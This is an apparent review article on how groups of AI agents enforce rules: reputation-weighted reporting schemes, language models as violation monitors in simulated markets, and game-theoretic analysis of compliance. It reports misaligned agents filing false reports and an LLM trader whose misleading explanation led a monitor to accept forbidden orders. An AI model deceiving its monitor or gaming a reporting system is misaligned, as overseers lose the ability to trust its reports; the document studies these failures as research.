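- Naive removes every agent that somebody reports.
- Checked has a small language model examine each report and removes the accused agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
- Backfire works like Checked but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the model examines the case only when the score reaches 2/3.
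- EscRepVote works like RepVote but penalises invalid reports more heavily, with a larger penalty for each new one.

Suppose an agent has filed *v* reports that the model accepted and *w* that it rejected. Its reputation under RepVote is

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + w}.$$

A new agent starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces *w* with a penalty that grows with each invalid report:

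$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + w)}.$$

After three valid and three invalid reports, an agent's reputation under RepVote is 5/9, or about 0.56. Under EscRepVote with *k* = 3, the penalty is 3 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 18, so the reputation is 5/24, or about 0.21. Triggering a check would take two reports from agents with a reputation of 0.56, or four from agents with a reputation of 0.21.

The difference grows if an agent keeps mixing valid and invalid reports. The middle column below uses a penalty of 3 for every invalid report, without escalation:

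| Valid and invalid reports | RepVote | Fixed penalty of 3 | EscRepVote, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 of each | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 of each | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Under RepVote, the agent's reputation never falls below 0.5, so the agent can offset its false reports with true ones indefinitely. With the fixed penalty, its reputation settles at 0.25. Only the escalating penalty eventually removes nearly all of the agent's influence.

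But escalation also affects honest agents that make mistakes. Suppose 10% of an honest agent's reports are invalid. After 20 reports its reputation is 0.67, the same as at the start, but after 100 it is only 0.36. This may not matter in a game of 15 rounds, but on a platform that operates for years, an honest reporter would gradually lose influence unless the platform stopped counting old mistakes.

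Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism had removed over the rounds. These shares correspond to *d* and *f*. The resulting score is 1 for random removal, and higher is better. The best score in each row is in bold.

| Setting | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, trained on bad data | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
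| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hint of misuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, trained on bad data | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hint of misuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
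| Chatbot, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, trained on bad data | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, hint of misuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote ranks first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, although it comes first in only four. Backfire has the most first places, mainly where misaligned agents file so many false reports that they get themselves removed. It also has the worst score in the table, 0.72, because it removes honest agents for a single mistaken report. Backfire would probably be the better choice for a platform that knew its users would flood it with false reports. EscRepVote is safer when the platform doesn't know what to expect.

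Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are abstract and divide agents into only two types, good and bad. They didn't test whether an adversary could mislead the language model that checks the reports. They varied only how a mechanism processes reports, not how it collects them or what penalties it imposes. Their standard for judging violations agreed with a more expensive language model on 81% to 89% of agents and tended to miss violations.

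Half of the agents in their groups were misaligned, which made the test harder than Sun and colleagues', where at most 20% of agents were violating. But the test was also easier because a platform kept the records, paid for the checks and removed the offenders. Without a platform, the agents would have to agree on each other's reputations themselves.

### Language models as monitors

Ye and Steinhardt's better mechanisms all depend on a language model that can detect violations. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in simulated financial markets, using four current models and 900 marked transactions. Half of the transactions belonged to one of five patterns of market manipulation, such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and then cancels them. The models received each transaction with up to four others on either side.

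Luo and colleagues compared the models with fixed rules and with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the same records. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that were manipulation, and recall is the share of manipulation that the monitor flagged, which corresponds to *d*. F1 combines the two. Because half of the transactions were manipulation, precision and recall give a rough estimate of *f*. The last two columns show this estimate and the resulting difference.

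| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall (*d*) | Estimated *f* | *d* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% | 42% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.4% | 61.6% | 76.7% | 48% | 0.29 |
| Claude Fable | 70.0% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 59.5% | 91.7% | 62% | 0.29 |
| Fixed rules | 70.0% | 79.7% | 72.2% | 18% | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 10% | 0.81 |

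Kimi K3 has the highest F1 of the four language models, but it would deter violations much less than Claude Fable would. It catches more manipulation by flagging most transactions, including about 62% of the innocent ones. If the same error rates applied to the five-agent quota game, Claude Fable would be accurate enough for a boycott at *B* = 1, but the other three models would not quite be accurate enough even at *B* = 2.

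Logistic regression did better partly because it was trained on 900 labelled examples from the same simulator, while the language models received none. Some of the language models' errors were also hard to avoid, because one pattern depended on the end of a trading period, which the records didn't show. Still, a group with labelled examples of past violations would probably do better to train a simple classifier than to use one of these models, at least until the violators adapt.

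The models also relied on traders' names. When Luo and colleagues replaced names that revealed a trader's role with neutral ones, F1 fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, although the transactions were the same. A monitor that relies on names may miss a violator whose name doesn't suggest wrongdoing.

In another test, the models judged whether orders from a language model trader complied with the rules. The trader's explanations could be misleading. In one case, it noted that a price had risen by 15.4%, above the permitted 10%, but claimed that its order to sell followed every rule. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of 128 forbidden orders when it saw only the rules, the order and the trader's holdings. When it also read the trader's explanation, it accepted 19. Adding an instruction to explicitly check the order reduced this to 2. Neither change had a clear effect on the other three models.

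In Ye and Steinhardt's study, the model that checks reports also reads a written justification, in this case from the accuser. A persuasive accusation might mislead it in the same way, though neither study tested this.

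## Whether learning agents reach the compliant equilibrium

An accurate detector and willing boycotters can make violation unprofitable, but agents that learn by trial and error still have to discover this. Whether universal compliance is an equilibrium, whether it is the only one, and whether learners reach it are separate questions. The driving game has one equilibrium in which both cars keep left and another in which both keep right. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, but two learners that keep reacting to each other's recent play can circle around it without settling.

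Sun and colleagues' payoff tables provide evidence on the first two claims for two free agents with two strategies each. Under the boycott, mutual compliance is an equilibrium because an agent that stops complying alone loses 247.1 apples. It is the only equilibrium because an agent gains by switching to compliance when neither complies, but that gain is only 5.3 apples.

The experiments don't test whether learning agents reach the compliant equilibrium. The researchers decided in advance which agents would violate the regulation, and trained the agents separately for each cell of the table. The agents have no action that sets how many apples to take, so a violator apparently couldn't have learned to stop at three. When Sun and colleagues write that the equilibrium "transfers" to mutual compliance, they are comparing two tables, not describing agents that changed their behaviour.

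Each cell was trained separately, and its compliant agents had 30,000 episodes to become good at boycotting. A lone violator collects 481.0 apples against these experienced boycotters. An agent that tried violating early in training would probably do much better, because its neighbours wouldn't have learned to boycott yet.

### Building and checking an empirical game

Sun and colleagues produced these tables with one round of empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method that normally takes more than one. Wellman and colleagues describe it as a cycle in which the analyst estimates the payoffs, solves the game, and uses the solution to choose which strategies to add and which combinations to simulate next.

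Analysts measure how far a strategy profile is from equilibrium by its regret, the most that any player could gain by changing its own strategy alone:

$$\epsilon(x) = \max_i \max_{x_i'} \left[f_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - f_i(x_i, x_{-i})\right].$$

A Nash equilibrium has a regret of zero. In the boycott table, mutual violation has a regret of 5.3 apples, so it isn't an equilibrium. However, the gain from switching may be too small for a learning agent to detect.

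Checking one profile is much cheaper than ruling out all the others. If *n* players are interchangeable and each has *k* strategies, only the number of players using each strategy matters, so the game has

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}$$

distinct profiles. For ten agents that either comply or violate, there are 11, one for each number of violators from zero to ten. To check that universal compliance is an equilibrium, an analyst needs only the profiles with no violators and with one. To check that it is the only equilibrium, the analyst has to consider all 11.

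Sun and colleagues simulated three cases, with zero, one and two violators. These cover every possibility if the other eight agents can never violate. If the owners of those eight can also choose, there is almost certainly a second equilibrium in which all ten violate. Nobody would be boycotting violators, so an agent that switched to compliance would give up the extra apples without avoiding any sanction.

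Sampling error can more easily undermine the claim that mutual compliance is the only equilibrium than the claim that it is an equilibrium at all. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* gives a guarantee for exact equilibria of the estimated game, and *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) extends it to approximate ones. If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value and a profile has a regret of at most γ in the estimated game, its true regret is at most 2ε + γ. By the same reasoning, mutual compliance remains an equilibrium under the boycott as long as no payoff is off by more than about 123 apples, whereas an error of 2.7 apples could create a second equilibrium.

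Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* that, with high probability, every equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game, and every approximate equilibrium of the estimated game is an approximate equilibrium of the true one. An analyst looking for rival equilibria therefore has to consider every profile with small estimated regret, which under the boycott includes mutual violation.

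Such guarantees can require a lot of data. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues note that the standard bound becomes impractical as games grow, and add an alternative based on a different statistical measure. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) describes bounds that account for how much the payoffs vary. Researchers have used these bounds to discard profiles with provably high regret, so that the remaining simulations can go to profiles that are harder to rule out.

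### Strategies outside the table

More simulations of the same two strategies can't show whether a third would do better. The gaps in a table can be misleading, as in Wellman and colleagues' example of three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the next item is worth to it. With fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 available, the only equilibrium is for all three bidders to offer 0.3, which earns each 51.5. A bidder that switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, which is 7.3 less.

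A further simulation used a fraction of 0.4. The bidder earned 50.5, more than the midpoint of the two known payoffs, which is about 47.9. The equilibrium held, but this smaller deviation reduced the bidder's payoff by only about 1, compared with 7.3 for the larger one.

For a quota, the obvious missing strategy is to exceed it slightly. Suppose a harvester gains 1 for each extra apple and loses 3 from a boycott, and the detector labels it with probability *e*²/4 if it takes *e* extra apples. Taking two extra apples always leads to a label, so the harvester ends up 1 worse off than if it had complied. If it takes one, it gains 1 and loses an average of 0.75, which leaves it 0.25 better off. A table that includes only full compliance and two extra apples would show compliance as a strict equilibrium, even though the harvester does better by taking one extra apple.

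This trick doesn't work against Sun and colleagues' quota rule, which detects even a single extra apple. Their trained classifier for the diminishing reward is more vulnerable because it probably makes most of its mistakes on agents that almost comply.

Analysts can search for such deviations automatically. They compute an equilibrium of the current empirical game, look for a strategy that does better against it, add that strategy to the table and repeat. Wellman and colleagues name PSRO as one of the most popular versions of this method. DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2017, and it uses deep reinforcement learning to find the new strategies.

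A researcher could test whether universal compliance is an equilibrium in the ten-agent game by training one agent, free to take any number of apples, against nine compliant boycotters. If the agent collected more than 728.1 apples, universal compliance would not be an equilibrium. If it collected fewer, the result would support the claim but not prove it, because the agent might have missed a better policy.

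### A tipping point for compliance

The likely second equilibrium matters because learners can end up there. Suppose everybody in a large population is free to comply or violate, and every complier also boycotts. Let *x* be the share that complies, *g* the gain from violating, and *s* the loss to a violator if everyone else boycotts it. If the sanction is proportional to the number of boycotters, a violator loses *sx*, and complying pays only when

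$$x \ge \frac{g}{s}.$$

With *g* = 3 and *s* = 5, the tipping point is 60%. If a random tenth of the agents reconsider each season and choose whichever option pays better, the compliant share develops as follows from two starting points:

| Season | Starting above the tipping point | Starting below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 79.3% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 87.8% | 19.2% |
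| 20 | 95.7% | 6.7% |

Universal compliance and universal violation are both strict equilibria here, because an agent loses 2 by violating alone and 3 by complying alone. The two columns have the same rule, payoffs and adjustment process, and differ only in the starting share.

Learning agents normally change more gradually than this. Wellman and colleagues note that Q-learning and other standard methods are formally related to replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy spreads faster the more it outperforms the average. In this example, the compliant share would change at a rate proportional to

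$$x(1-x)(sx-g).$$

The tipping point is the same, but near it the two options give almost equal rewards, so behavior changes slowly. At 61%, compliance grows about a thirteenth as fast as at 80%. A researcher who stopped training too early could easily mistake this slow change for a stable outcome.

Compliers also lose some payoff by boycotting violators, which raises the tipping point. If each complier loses *k*(1 − *x*), complying is worthwhile only when *x* ≥ (*g* + *k*)/(*s* + *k*). With *k* = 1, the tipping point is 67%, so a population starting at 65% compliance would collapse instead of recovering.

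When all agents have the same incentives, the model supports Sun and colleagues' untested claim that a regulation with too little support will eventually lose it all. But suppose half of the agents gain 3 by violating and the other half gain only 1, with 55% of each half complying at first. Those that gain 3 have a tipping point of 60%, so they gradually stop complying. Those that gain 1 have a tipping point of 20%, so they all come to comply, and the population settles at 50% compliance. In an orchard, weak harvesters that have little to gain from a violation might keep following a rule that the strong ones have abandoned.

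### How much compliance a boycott needs

Sun and colleagues require the compliant share M to be a majority and give no more precise lower limit. A majority has no special significance in the model. If the gain from violating, *g*, is 1 and *s* is 5, a compliant share of 20% is enough. If *g* is larger than *s*, even a boycott by everyone else fails.

M also stands for agents that always comply, like Sun and colleagues' compliant agents. If this committed share is above the tipping point, everyone else has a reason to comply from any starting point, and universal compliance is the only equilibrium. With a committed share of only 30%, a population that started at 55% compliance would fall to 30% and stay there. Assuming that 80% always comply therefore largely solves the problem before the boycott begins.

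The experiments allow a rough estimate of the tipping points. Dividing a violator's measured loss by the compliant share at the time gives *s*, and dividing the gain from violating by *s* gives the tipping point:

| Experiment | Compliant share | Estimated tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal agents, *B* = 1 | 80% | 37% |
| Five equal agents, *B* = 2 | 80% | 26% |
| Strong violator, *B* = 1.5 | 80% | 74% |
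| Strong violator, *B* = 2 | 80% | 71% |
| Ten agents, one violator, *B* = 2 | 90% | 41% |

The estimated tipping point for ten agents is almost certainly too low, because a second violator weakened the boycott much more than the model assumes. At 80% compliance, complying was only slightly better than violating. If a third violator weakened the boycott further, the tipping point would be just below 80%, and the assumed compliant share would barely exceed it. The estimates for the five-agent games might be too low for the same reason, but nobody tested a second violator in those games.

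### Why independent learners may miss an equilibrium

Even above the tipping point, agents have to discover from their own rewards that complying benefits them. One obstacle is that their environment is non-stationary, meaning it keeps changing as the other agents learn.

Suppose an agent first tries violating while its neighbours are still bad at boycotting, and comes to value violation at 5 and compliance at 3. The neighbours then improve, and violation is worth only 1. If each attempt moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result, it will violate seven more times before compliance looks better. This delay is short for one agent, but if many agents go through it together, few of them boycott in the meantime, so the value of violation doesn't fall to 1 and their high estimates remain correct.

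Delayed sanctions cause a different difficulty. Say a violation gains 2 apples immediately but leads to a boycott that takes away 4 apples 100 steps later. The agent's total harvest falls by 2, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as only about 1.5 apples, so the agent prefers to violate. An agent that gave future apples their full weight would still face the credit assignment problem of working out which of its last hundred actions had caused the loss.

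Exploration can also prevent an agent from learning how much reward compliance brings. Learners such as Sun and colleagues' occasionally take random actions, and a single one can break the quota. If a learner could take any number of apples and accidentally exceeded the quota in one step out of 200, it would complete fewer than 1% of 1,000-step episodes without a violation. If labels lasted until the end of the episode, the other agents would boycott it in almost every episode, even if it complied the rest of the time. A label that expired after 20 compliant steps would give it a much better chance to learn, because it would complete 20 steps without an accident about 90% of the time.

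### Learning to punish, then to comply

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained agents that began with random behaviour and had to learn both to enforce rules and to follow them. Each population had 12 agents with separate neural networks, and eight of them played in each 1,000-step episode. Agents earned 4 points for every berry they ate, and berries were plentiful enough that the agents hardly competed for them.

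One kind of berry was poisonous. It also gave 4 points at first, but 100 steps later it reduced the value of all further berries to 1 point. By then an agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to tell which one was responsible.

Agents could hit one another with a beam, which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- With no rules, nobody gained by using the beam.
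- With one taboo, eating a poisonous berry marked an agent with a colour that only the others could see. Hitting a marked agent earned the punisher a net 15 points and removed the mark.
- With two taboos, eating a certain harmless berry had the same consequences.

Agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with the taboo, because the punishment usually followed much sooner than the poisoning. After the initial learning, groups with the taboo also earned more in total than those without rules, even though every punishment of a marked agent reduced the group's total by 20 points.

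Partway through training, groups with two taboos earned more than groups with one, even though the second taboo protects nobody and leads to more punishment. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and found a clear advantage in the fourth and fifth. There was also an advantage in the sixth, but the evidence for it was weaker after correcting for ten comparisons. The second taboo helped agents learn faster, but the results don't show a lasting difference in rewards.

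The order in which agents learned explains the benefit. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and finally learned to avoid the taboo berries. Agents have to learn to avoid each kind of berry separately, but chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so violations of the harmless taboo gave them additional practice at it.

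Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (correlation −0.79). With two taboos the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance. The researchers also tested trained agents one at a time in a room with a single berry or a marked agent. Those trained under two taboos avoided the poison more and punished sooner.

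Unlike a quota, the taboo on poison benefits the agent that obeys it, so a well-informed agent would avoid the poison without enforcement. The harmless berry is closer to a regulation in Sun and colleagues' sense, because an unpunished agent would gain 4 points by eating it. The agents learned to avoid this berry too, which is better evidence that learners can give up a profitable violation than anything in the 2019 experiments. But they gave up little, because other berries were easy to find, and a punishment took away almost nine times as many points as the berry gave.

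Köster and colleagues' environment also did much of what a group without an authority would have to do for itself, by marking every offender correctly and rewarding agents for punishing them. Köster and colleagues acknowledge they did not show that punishment would emerge without this reward. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned which behaviour to punish, but they too received a bonus for punishing it.

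In the tipping model, *s* is fixed, but among learners it starts near zero and rises as they practise boycotting. Violation could therefore be profitable early on, even with enough willing boycotters, because they aren't yet good at boycotting. If everyone complied from the start, the agents would get no practice at it.

### Inferring a rule from other agents' sanctions

Language models start with much more knowledge than these agents, so they might work out a rule by watching what happens to others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NormGym* by placing a newcomer in simulated communities such as a café or a clothing shop. Each community had a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to use or how to queue. The researchers invented all 50 rules so that models couldn't simply recall familiar manners.

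The newcomer spent 200 steps among other agents while pursuing goals such as ordering at the counter and leaving. Whenever an agent broke the rule, a red cross appeared on it for one step. The newcomer then took a test in which it could no longer revise its idea of the rule. By design, the shortest route to the goals broke the rule in every test. To succeed, the newcomer had to reach both goals without breaking the rule.

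| Newcomer | Success, familiar layout | Success, new layout | Goals reached, familiar layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Deep Q-learning, better version | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People, best result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

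Four smaller open models succeeded at most 3.3% of the time on familiar layouts. The human result covers only 25 of the rules and uses the best performance on each, so an average person would probably do worse.

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its success rate when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working it out. The models learned mostly from being sanctioned themselves, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep a certain distance from members of another group. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a sanction, but changed its mind only after receiving a sanction for one of its own moves.

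This limits how far a group can deter newcomers by punishing someone else. If each agent learns mainly from its own punishment, the group has to catch and sanction every newcomer at least once. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose only from 0% to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

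The deep Q-learning result is more directly relevant to Sun and colleagues' agents, which used a version of the same method. Li and colleagues trained a new learner for each rule, for a million steps. With the simpler of two networks, the learner reached all its goals when violations and collisions carried no penalties, but only 10.7% of them when they did. The penalties apparently interfered with learning the task and didn't teach the learner the rule. The other agents followed fixed scripts, so the failure can't be due to several agents learning at once.

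A boycott would be harder to learn from than these sanctions, which were public, immediate and always correct. A boycotted harvester finds fewer apples than it expected, with no red cross to mark the punishment. It would have to work out that its neighbours are responsible and which of its earlier actions they object to. A group can avoid most of this difficulty by announcing the rule, although an agent that knows the rule may still gain by breaking it.
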